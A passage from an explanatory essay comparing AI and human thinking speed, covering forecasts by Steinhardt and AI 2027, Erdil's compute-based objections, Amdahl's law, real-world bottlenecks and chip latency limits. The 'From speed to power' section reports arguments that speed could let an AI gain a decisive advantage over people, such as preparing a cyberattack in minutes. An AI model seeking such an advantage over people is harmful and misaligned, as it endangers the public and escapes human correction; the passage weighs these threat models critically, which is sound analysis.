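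Steinhardt also described a way to run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Engineers can spread each layer's arithmetic over many more chips, so that each chip does less work per token. By his estimate, a developer who accepts *k* times less total output can make each stream *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, the developer can replace 125 copies running at 5 times human speed with one copy running at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt thought this would work up to a speedup of at least 100 times, although he noted that newer chips might reduce the possible speedup.

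He expected the developer of a 2030 model to have enough chips to run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, which could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. He added that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. The figure of 360,000 copies seems to be a mistake, because by his own rule the 1.8 million copies would become only 14,400 at the higher speed, and those would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

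In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others released in April 2025, a company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, at about 30 times human speed in March 2027. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast as people. The scenario assumes that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run a million AI copies at 50 times human speed, mostly on specialised chips, using 6% of its computing power.

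The forecasts are easier to compare with real services once we convert them into tokens a second.

| Forecast | Multiple of human speed | Tokens a second | A similar speed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median for 2030 | 5 | 42 | GPT-6 Astra, standard: 54 |
| Steinhardt, upper end of range | 20 | 170 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, standard: 222 |
| Steinhardt, copies exchanged for speed | 125 | 1,040 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed: over 1,000 (vendor's claim) |
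| AI 2027, Agent-3 | 30 | 400 | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast: up to about 430 (from vendor's claim) |
| AI 2027, Agent-4 | 50 | 670 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast: up to 750 (vendor's claim) |

Both forecasts of serial speed were conservative. GPT-4.1 was already writing about 106 tokens a second in 2025, so leading models passed Steinhardt's median for 2030 at least five years early. Thirteen months before the date in the scenario, OpenAI claimed that a real service ran at Agent-4's speed.

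The scenario in AI 2027 also depends on running many copies at that speed. Agent-4's 300,000 copies would together write 200 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's count implies that all providers combined were writing about 130 million a second in May 2026, mostly at lower speeds. A model that writes as fast as Agent-4 would also not necessarily be as good at research.

The scenario's dates are less certain than its precise numbers suggest. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication. Nearly everyone on the team still considered it one of the most likely timelines. The group's more recent *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates when AI will automate coding. The estimate is based on revenue, the length of tasks that models can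 complete, and how much AI already speeds up research, which gets the most weight. It does not use serial speed as an input.

Every multiple in the table depends on an estimate of how fast people think, which is hard to measure. Steinhardt's 380 words a minute comes from a study of inner speech, which found that people think in brief flashes of words. Expanding those flashes into full sentences raises the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. At 54 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra is 6.5 times as fast as a person by the lower figure but slower than a person by the higher one. Steinhardt adds that models use more words than they need, but that they also write things, such as computer code, that people produce much more slowly than they think.

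A speedup of 10,000 is far beyond any of these services. By Steinhardt's lower figure, it requires 83,000 tokens a second, more than 1,500 times GPT-6 Astra's standard speed. Taalas' chip writes 17,000 tokens a second, about 2,000 times as fast as a person thinks, but it runs a small model from 2024.

### From speed to power

Yudkowsky and Soares think that being far ahead in only one or two respects, such as speed, may give an AI a decisive advantage over people. They note that human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have often dominated others through fairly small leads in technology, science and planning, without any difference in their brains. Small leads can also grow quickly, because a group can use each gain to make the next. *If Anyone Builds It* describes AI's likely advantages as large. In Steinhardt's nearer-term example, a model running at 125 times human speed could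 do a day's thinking in minutes, including preparing a cyberattack.

Speed leads to power only if the mind is already good at the work. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as having all of a person's abilities, but real systems may be fast without being capable. Celeris-1, for example, writes 28 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra but scored 6 on the index where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.

The mind also has to work for a long time without going wrong. One day at 10,000 times human speed is 27 years of thought, with almost no chance for anyone outside to correct a mistake. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. At 10,000 times human speed, five of those days would take 43 seconds.

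Thinking must also account for most of the time a task takes, or the mind must find a way around the other delays. In AI 2027, Agent-4's 300,000 copies speed up progress in algorithms only about fiftyfold, because they must wait for computing power to run their experiments. Yudkowsky's civilisation waits a very long time while the aliens' laboratories work, until it has machines that can act at closer to its own pace. The story assumes that such machines are possible and that people can design them mostly by thought.

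Finally, the speed advantage has to be one-sided. Gwern notes that a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most trades, but that advantage disappears if rivals buy the same equipment. The conquistadors are a poor example here, because smallpox and large armies of local allies also helped them. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best agents to itself, but OpenAI sells the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.2 to anyone with a $200 monthly subscription, so a rival or a defender can use it too.

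## The view that the real advantage is numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares base their 10,000-fold speedup on how much faster transistors switch than neurons fire. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects to this kind of comparison because a chip can do almost nothing useful in one clock cycle. By his estimate, the language models of the time produced tokens one after another at close to human reading speed. Their advantage was that the same machines could work on many requests at once.

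### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil, who was a researcher at Epoch AI, uses the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second. Reaching the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reaching the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Starting each operation also takes time. Most of a language model's work consists of matrix multiplications, and because of these delays, even the smallest one takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

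Such a small multiplication wastes most of the chip's capacity. To get close to the chip's advertised rate of arithmetic, a multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds. A typical model had around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before. The time for one forward pass is then:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

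If a pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token per stream, each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, however many other streams the chip serves in the same pass.

A huge lead in clock speed can shrink to a much smaller lead in writing speed. The A100 chip goes through about 28 million clock ticks per token. A skilled typist, at 2.7 tokens a second, takes about 370 milliseconds per token, long enough for a neuron firing a hundred times a second to fire 37 times. The chip ticks 14 million times as fast as the neuron fires, but it needs about 760,000 times as many ticks per token as the neuron's 37 firings, so it writes only about 19 times as fast as the typist.

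In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader pointed out that the gap between two firings of a neuron is not long enough for a useful thought either. This makes the ratio of processor clock speed to neuron firing rate even less informative.

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models made a stronger reply. An H100 has roughly 560,000 multipliers, which all the model's parameters have to share. A designer could instead give each of 175 billion parameters its own multiplier, using about 310,000 times as much silicon. The engineer estimated that this machine would run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

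Erdil answered that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, about one for each connection in a brain, would cover two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer suggested linking 10,000 smaller chips with optical connections, but the time signals take to travel between those chips would add to the wait for each token.

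The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. Taalas' chip is a smaller machine of a similar kind. Erdil's argument is about the processors companies used in 2024, so it does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that physics allows a 10,000-fold speedup.

### Counting computation

Erdil thinks total computation is a better measure than clock speed. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, similar to one H100, although the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. A leading model in 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations for one forward pass, which produces one token. A computer with the brain's capacity could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens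 a second. A model producing a single stream of 50 tokens a second performs at most a twentieth as many operations as the brain does in the same time, so Erdil concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

By this measure, speed and numbers are interchangeable. Ten thousand H100s do about as much arithmetic as 10,000 brains and draw 7 megawatts. If engineers knew how to run a human-like mind on them, the owner might run either one mind at 10,000 times human speed or 10,000 minds at human speed.

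Erdil also multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by 8 billion people, which gives 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second for all of humanity. If AI systems did orders of magnitude more than that, he would accept that their thinking had become faster than ours in an important sense. He gives no total for the world's machines. One reader calculated that the 2 million H100s due to ship in 2024 were equivalent to 46,511 people, but the reader's own formula gives about 465,000, so they seem to have lost a factor of ten. By Erdil's figures, the chips would be equivalent to 2 million people.

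A more recent estimate uses token counts from May 2026, when all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, according to Exponential View. If each token took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, the models did as much arithmetic as 500,000 to 5 million brains, or at most 1/1,600 of humanity's total. The estimate leaves out the computing used to train models, and today's models may use more operations per token. If token processing kept growing tenfold a year, the machines would pass humanity's total in roughly three to four years.

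That date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second matches the central estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to do what the brain does. He also compared parts of the brain, such as the visual cortex, with artificial systems that do similar jobs, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough, and finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

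At tenfold growth a year, each factor of ten in the estimate for the brain moves the date by a year. Machines pass humanity about one to two years after May 2026 if 10¹³ is right, and five to six years after if 10¹⁷ is right.

Carlsmith's figure is an amount of computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain with the right software. He also warns against treating it as the brain's equivalent, since a better program might need less. Arithmetic is often not the main obstacle. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

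A reader of Erdil's post similarly objected that the owner of a chip can use its arithmetic for anything, while the brain's figure is an estimate of what goes on inside it. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation they use. This is a good reason to compare two language models by their computation, but a weaker one for comparing a model with a brain, because the two may use very different amounts for the same result.

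### Speed against quality

Matthew Barnett, a colleague of Erdil's at Epoch AI, made a related economic argument. Developers can often make a model better by making it larger, but a larger model usually writes more slowly. Many people chose GPT-4 over the faster GPT-3.5 for its better answers. Barnett saw no fundamental reason why this trade-off should favour minds that run far faster than people. For the hardest and most valuable work, such as running a company, he guessed that buyers would settle on models within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed. Some might even be slower than people, if a better decision is worth the wait.

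The person Barnett was debating expected this to fail once AI had transformed the economy. If output doubled every few weeks, machines would have to think much faster to design and build things at that pace. Barnett answered that physical limits could favour either faster or slower models, depending on how much extra quality the slower ones provide.

So far the market fits Barnett's guess fairly well. Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer on Artificial Analysis' November leaderboard, was also the slowest of the ten best models with published times. But there is also demand for speed. OpenAI presents its Ultrafast service as a way to turn speed into "a competitive advantage". At 750 tokens a second, the service is about 90 times as fast as a person by Steinhardt's lower estimate of how fast people think, which is just inside Barnett's range.

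Several people in the discussion of Erdil's post thought that models were already much faster than people in the sense that matters. One reader proposed comparing the time each takes only on tasks that both can do. By this standard, the reader said, the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and much cheaper. Another reader calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes, but accepted that models could mostly produce only routine code.

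Erdil replied that these comparisons ignore quality. By the same logic, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Systems that do one narrow job can be extremely fast, but they tend to slow down as they become more general. In his view, GPT-4 thought faster than GPT-3.5 on any hard problem, even though GPT-3.5 wrote more tokens per second.

The calculator example is a good objection to any claim that a machine simply "thinks" a certain number of times faster than a person. It is a weaker objection to comparing their speeds on shared tasks, because a calculator shares only arithmetic with people, while GPT-4 could also write essays, translate and program. The reader who proposed that comparison suggested using the hardest tasks that both the machine and a person can do. For AI to speed up history, as some writers expect, those tasks would have to include research. If a model like those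 of 2024 learned to do research on its own, the reader expected it to be 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, unless it had to search through a very large number of possible solutions for each result.

Chess programs of the 1990s are an example of machines that were good but slow. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil argued that programs on home computers could also have played at that level, but only with far more time per move than a person needs. Another reader doubted this, partly because a home computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and a program that has run out of memory gains little from extra time.

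### How the 50-token limit failed

Erdil wrote in January 2024 that his limit explained why no one offered language models at much more than 50 tokens a second. By July, Groq was claiming 330 tokens a second. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol works out to 1.3 milliseconds per token, a fifteenth of Erdil's 20 milliseconds.

The failed assumption was that each multiplication has to use the hardware efficiently. A provider can spread the work over more chips, as Steinhardt described, or serve fewer users at once, and accept that more of the hardware sits idle. By Erdil's own figures, 200 multiplications at the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. If GPT-5.6 Sol also needs 200 multiplications per token, each one takes less than 7 microseconds. OpenAI does not publish how many the model needs, and with speculative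 decoding each pass could take longer.

The hardware has changed as well. The 4.5 microseconds include delays particular to Nvidia's chip, and Cerebras avoids many of them by keeping the whole model in memory on its own chips. Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second, or 59 microseconds per token. Its model has 32 layers, so by Erdil's count of two multiplications a layer, each multiplication would take less than a microsecond.

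Erdil was still right that clock speed tells us little about how fast a model thinks. A chip running at a billion ticks a second goes through more than a million ticks in 1.3 milliseconds, and 59,000 even in Taalas' 59 microseconds. Two chips with the same clock speed can differ a hundredfold in how many tokens they produce a second.

Extra speed also still involves a trade-off, which may be a higher price or lower quality. Anthropic charges more for its fast mode, and users of Taalas' small model get lower-quality answers. Cerebras (2026) emphasises that it reached 750 tokens a second without changing GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers should get the same answers sooner. But under Steinhardt's rule, a fifteenfold speedup on ordinary processors would cut their total output to about a quarter.

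### What counts as one unit of thought

Whether a model thinks faster than a person depends on what we count. The table compares models running at two speeds with a person, using a typist's output, Steinhardt's two estimates of inner speech, and Erdil's figures for arithmetic. OpenAI does not disclose how much arithmetic its models do per token, so the last row assumes the 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations that Erdil gave for models in 2024.

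| What we count | A person, per second | Model at 54 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text typed | 2.7 tokens | 20 times as fast | 280 times |
| Inner speech, in brief flashes | 8.3 tokens | 6.5 times | 90 times |
| Inner speech, as full sentences | 93 tokens | 0.6 times | 8 times |
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ operations | 0.005 to 0.05 times | 0.08 to 0.75 times |

At its standard speed, GPT-6 Astra is 20 times as fast as a person if we count typed text, but at least 18 times slower if we count arithmetic. We can avoid choosing a unit by comparing how long each takes to finish the same task, but this works only for tasks that both can finish, and the ratio can vary greatly between tasks.

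A count of the brain's arithmetic includes everything the brain does, much of which has nothing to do with the problem a person is working on. According to Zheng and Meister, the senses take in at least a billion bits a second, while behaviour carries about 10. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain does 10¹⁴ operations for each bit of behaviour. A model whose tokens carry about four bits each does at most 2.5 × 10¹¹ per bit, about 400 times fewer. Erdil's measure is fairer if most of the brain's extra work makes human thoughts better. If most of it goes on seeing, moving and keeping the body running, counting tokens is more accurate, and models have been faster than people for years. Neuroscientists do not yet know enough about what most of the brain's circuits do to say which is the case.

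## The view that the outside world sets the pace

Thinking is only part of getting something done. A biologist with an idea for a drug still has to grow cells, test the drug on people and satisfy a regulator, and thinking faster does little to shorten these steps. Several writers therefore expect even very fast machine minds to take years or decades to change the world.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described one version of this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He notes that the models of 2024 were already about that fast, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Yet he expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to take 5 to 10 years to make the biological progress that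 people would make in 50 to 100.

Amodei rejects both the idea that such minds would transform the world in seconds or days and the opposite idea, that data and institutions limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He borrows from economics the idea that the value of one input depends on the supply of the others. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, we can ask how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and what would run short next.

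### Five limits on intelligence

Cells and animals grow at their own pace. A culture can take days or weeks, an animal experiment can take months, and a study of long-term effects in people can take decades. Building hardware and communicating with people are also slow. Amodei groups these delays as the speed of the outside world. The delays add up when each experiment builds on the one before, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

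Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. titotal objected to the example of the webcam and the falling apple on similar grounds.

Some things are also too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity. In many such systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only three days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by six.

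Human constraints include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though all of them work. These constraints limit only an AI that respects them, and the fast civilisation in Yudkowsky's story does not.

Physical laws are the hardest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip becomes unreliable if its transistors are packed too densely. Erasing a bit of information takes at least a certain amount of energy, which limits how much computing can happen in a given space.

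Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments that collect the missing data. They might also help reform clinical trials. The other inputs would therefore limit a fast mind severely at first, but less as it found alternatives.

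### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

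The evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes only from ideas that worked. In the 1980s, nobody could tell which of many odd features of bacteria would turn out useful. A faster thinker would have more good ideas, but also more bad ones that only experiments could rule out.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both would mean an average of at least a century of progress per year. The difference is that experiments and new equipment need some minimum time and a few rounds of trial and error. One year may be too short for that, but ten years leave enough time, and laboratories can pursue many independent discoveries at once.

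His forecast for medicine has hardly changed since 2024, when he wrote that the cures he hoped for might come in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI arrived early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He still gave 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases. Both ranges run from about 2031 to 2036. The recent acceleration did not lead him to predict earlier cures, though that may only mean that AI has arrived as early as he hoped.

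Amodei has also come to want some limits on speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that the law set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people.

### Years or decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread through the economy much as electricity and computers did. In his slides on the argument, *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

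Each stage has its own "speed limits". A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. People need time to learn a new tool, and some uses have to meet safety requirements first. Firms then have to reorganise their work, and laws and social norms have to change. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the same series, predicts that these delays will slow AI's effects on jobs.

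Narayanan gives self-driving cars, which took decades, as one example. Developers learn a great deal from cars on real roads, but the cars' current safety limits how many they can put there, so experience builds up slowly. Another is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years.

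Amodei accepts many of the same obstacles but expects them to cause much less delay. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that change would be "extremely fast, but not instant". He described one exponential curve for what models can do and another, somewhat later, for their spread through the economy. Adoption takes time because a firm might have to change its security permissions, rewrite an old program that checks new code or get approval from its lawyers. He said large companies were adopting Anthropic's coding tool faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups.

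Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models simply cannot do the job. An AI can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company can copy one that is already known to work well. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it all the time. If models could really replace workers, Patel argued, companies should find it easier to adopt them than to hire people.

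His comparison works for tasks that a new employee could do from a desk without anyone else changing how they work. It is weaker where the gain depends on reorganising the firm, because hiring one more person does not require a reorganisation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, they need not continue at the pace of earlier technologies. Firms may be able to use AI to plan their own reorganisation, which factories could not do with electric motors.

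### Experiments in AI research

Research on AI itself also faces these delays, even though it happens mostly on computers. Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes time and many chips. In AI 2027, these waits are why Agent-4's copies, which amount to 15 million researchers working at human speed, speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold.

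*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists costly experiments, the need to retrain models from scratch, and the growing difficulty of finding new improvements as possible bottlenecks. It concludes that none of them is decisive, and that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress perhaps tenfold. It estimates that better software accounts for about half of recent AI progress and more computing power for the rest. If software improved ten times as fast and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast.

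### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows how much the slow parts of a job matter. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits, because part of each program has to run in sequence. The same reasoning works for any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

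Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which a model spends 80 hours writing and 20 hours waiting for tests, so *p* is 0.8. If a service like GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast makes the model write 14 times as fast, the writing takes 5.7 hours and the project takes 25.7:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/14) = 3.9

If the model wrote instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the gain can never exceed 5 times.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 10,000 times | No limit |
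|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

An extremely fast mind can make full use of its speed only on jobs that consist almost entirely of thought. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed can finish a job even 5,000 times sooner only if everything other than thinking takes no more than about one ten-thousandth of the original time. In an eight-hour day, that is less than three seconds.

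By the same formula, faster thinking alone could speed up a biology project tenfold only if thinking took at least 90% of the time, which is hard to believe when a single culture may take weeks. But Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, and a field with enough laboratories working in parallel can make ten times as many discoveries a year without finishing any of them sooner. Amodei's forecast relies heavily on such parallel work, as well as on researchers choosing better experiments.

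### Redesigning the work

People who expect larger effects reply that *p* is not fixed, because a fast thinker could change how the job is done. It could replace some tests with simulations, design each experiment to reveal more, and run experiments in parallel that people would run one after another. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around Amodei's bottlenecks, when AI would apply many times more intellectual labour to them than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic.

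The gain from redesign can be large. Suppose the 20 hours of tests in the earlier example are four tests of five hours each. If the model thinks instantly and runs all four at once, the project takes 5 hours instead of 100. That is 20 times faster, compared with 5 times faster if the tests run one after another. When the choice of each test depends on the result of the last, the model could still run every test it might need at the same time. If each test has three possible results, that would take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tests instead of four. The project would still take 5 hours but would need ten times the equipment.

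That is often practical in software, where a test is another program and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Mathematics may suit fast thinkers even better, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step of one written in a formal language.

Even in software, though, other delays soon set the pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that human review will hold up AI development if people cannot check code as fast as the company's model Claude writes it. Anthropic now also has Claude review each change. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier failures of its website. Dropping human review would therefore save time but would probably cause more failures.

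Security work has the same problem. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and defenders now struggle to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Fixes can involve many organisations, each with its own systems to test and update.

Redesign is harder in clinical trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through trials and approval, and warns that a large number of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" the system. He suggests that simulations could replace some animal tests and help choose doses. Trials could also use fewer volunteers by comparing patients with a group modelled from existing data.

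To see how much such reforms matter, suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and another 7.5 years to go through trials and review. Instant discovery would shorten the total from 11.5 years to 7.5, making the process only about 1.5 times as fast. Cutting trials and review to one year, without speeding up discovery, would make it 2.3 times as fast. Doing both would make it 11.5 times as fast.

Approval within a year is possible in some cases. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in 9 months, and Amodei thinks 2 months would have been enough. More effective drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. But COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching it that researchers could soon see whether the vaccines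 worked. A treatment for a disease that develops over ten years takes much longer to judge, unless an early sign in the body reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei admits that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, we might not know it by then.

Construction is also harder to redesign. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and they cannot put up the tenth floor before the ninth. They can save time by making parts in a factory while the foundations set, but they still need land, permits, materials and a connection to the power grid. These delays also affect AI, because fast models need chip factories and power stations. Anthropic lists chip production and grid expansion among the things that could limit further progress in AI.

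## What limits the speed of a single stream

The speed of a single stream depends mainly on how quickly chips can read a model's parameters from memory and exchange results with one another. Erdil's 2024 post put the practical limit at about 50 tokens a second, and companies passed it within months. Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025) replaced that estimate with a detailed model of the hardware, which gives top speeds of roughly 100 to 215 tokens a second for large models on Nvidia's H100 chips. Some services in 2026 advertise speeds several times higher, but their methods all have drawbacks, usually extra hardware, lower quality or less flexibility.

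### Reading the parameters

To produce one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses. It has to read them all again for the next token, because the fast memory inside an ordinary chip is far too small to hold them. This sets a minimum time:

token latency ≥ bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte (8 bits) each takes up 70 gigabytes, and an H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second. Generating a token requires reading all the parameters, which takes at least 21 milliseconds, so a single stream can produce at most about 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 70 microseconds, so the chip's multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

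Providers use the idle time by batching. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to many users' requests before moving on to the next. Extra requests cost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at a point that Erdil calls the critical batch size:

critical batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so its critical batch size is about 300 requests. In larger batches, every stream slows down and the cost per token stops falling.

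If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, a single stream at 47 tokens a second costs nearly $12 per million tokens. With 300 streams, each at that speed, the cost falls to 4 cents per million. No provider would get quite that low, partly because the model leaves only 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory for all the requests' own data.

In this simplest case, a provider that admits fewer than 300 users pays more per token without making anyone's stream faster. Speed and cost trade off only when requests are long or several chips share the work. Smaller models on older chips leave just as much arithmetic capacity unused. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts a single stream from a model with 7 billion parameters at about 145 tokens a second on Nvidia's A100, although the chip's multipliers could support around 10,000.

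### Why more chips stop helping

Two chips can each hold half of the model and read their halves at the same time, which halves the reading time. But each chip then has only part of every result, so after each matrix multiplication the chips have to exchange their partial results and add them up before the next one can start. A standard model has four such steps in each layer.

Erdil assumes that a message takes 1 microsecond to pass between neighbouring chips. Engineers can cut each matrix along both its height and its width, so the number of chips that have to combine any one result grows only as the square root of the total. The results travel around this smaller group twice. For small batches, the time per token is then:

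token latency = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × bandwidth)

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

| H100 chips | Reading, ms | Exchanging results, ms | Total, ms | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
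| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 82 |

Speed peaks at about 26 chips. A provider with unlimited money would still gain nothing by adding a twenty-seventh, and 400 chips would be slower than eight. For large models, the latency at the peak is approximately:

minimum latency ≈ 3 × (layers × 4 × message time)^(2/3) × (bytes of parameters ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3)

Doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed by only 26%, while halving the message time raises it by 59%. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. Since top speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, that alone should make them about 2.9 times as fast. This is consistent with Groq's speed in 2024, which was generally two to three times that of the best service on Nvidia chips.

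The delay between chips also breaks Steinhardt's rule for trading total output for speed, because the rule accounts for the data that chips read and send but not the fixed time each message takes.

Larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones. Developers have increased the number of layers roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count, and at that rate the formula implies that latency grows as the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models follow this rule closely. Their best latencies were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest model's latency, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. In 2024 the fastest Nvidia-based service ran Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens a second. By the same rule, a model that used a trillion parameters for every token would have run at about 36 tokens a second.

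### Ceilings for particular models

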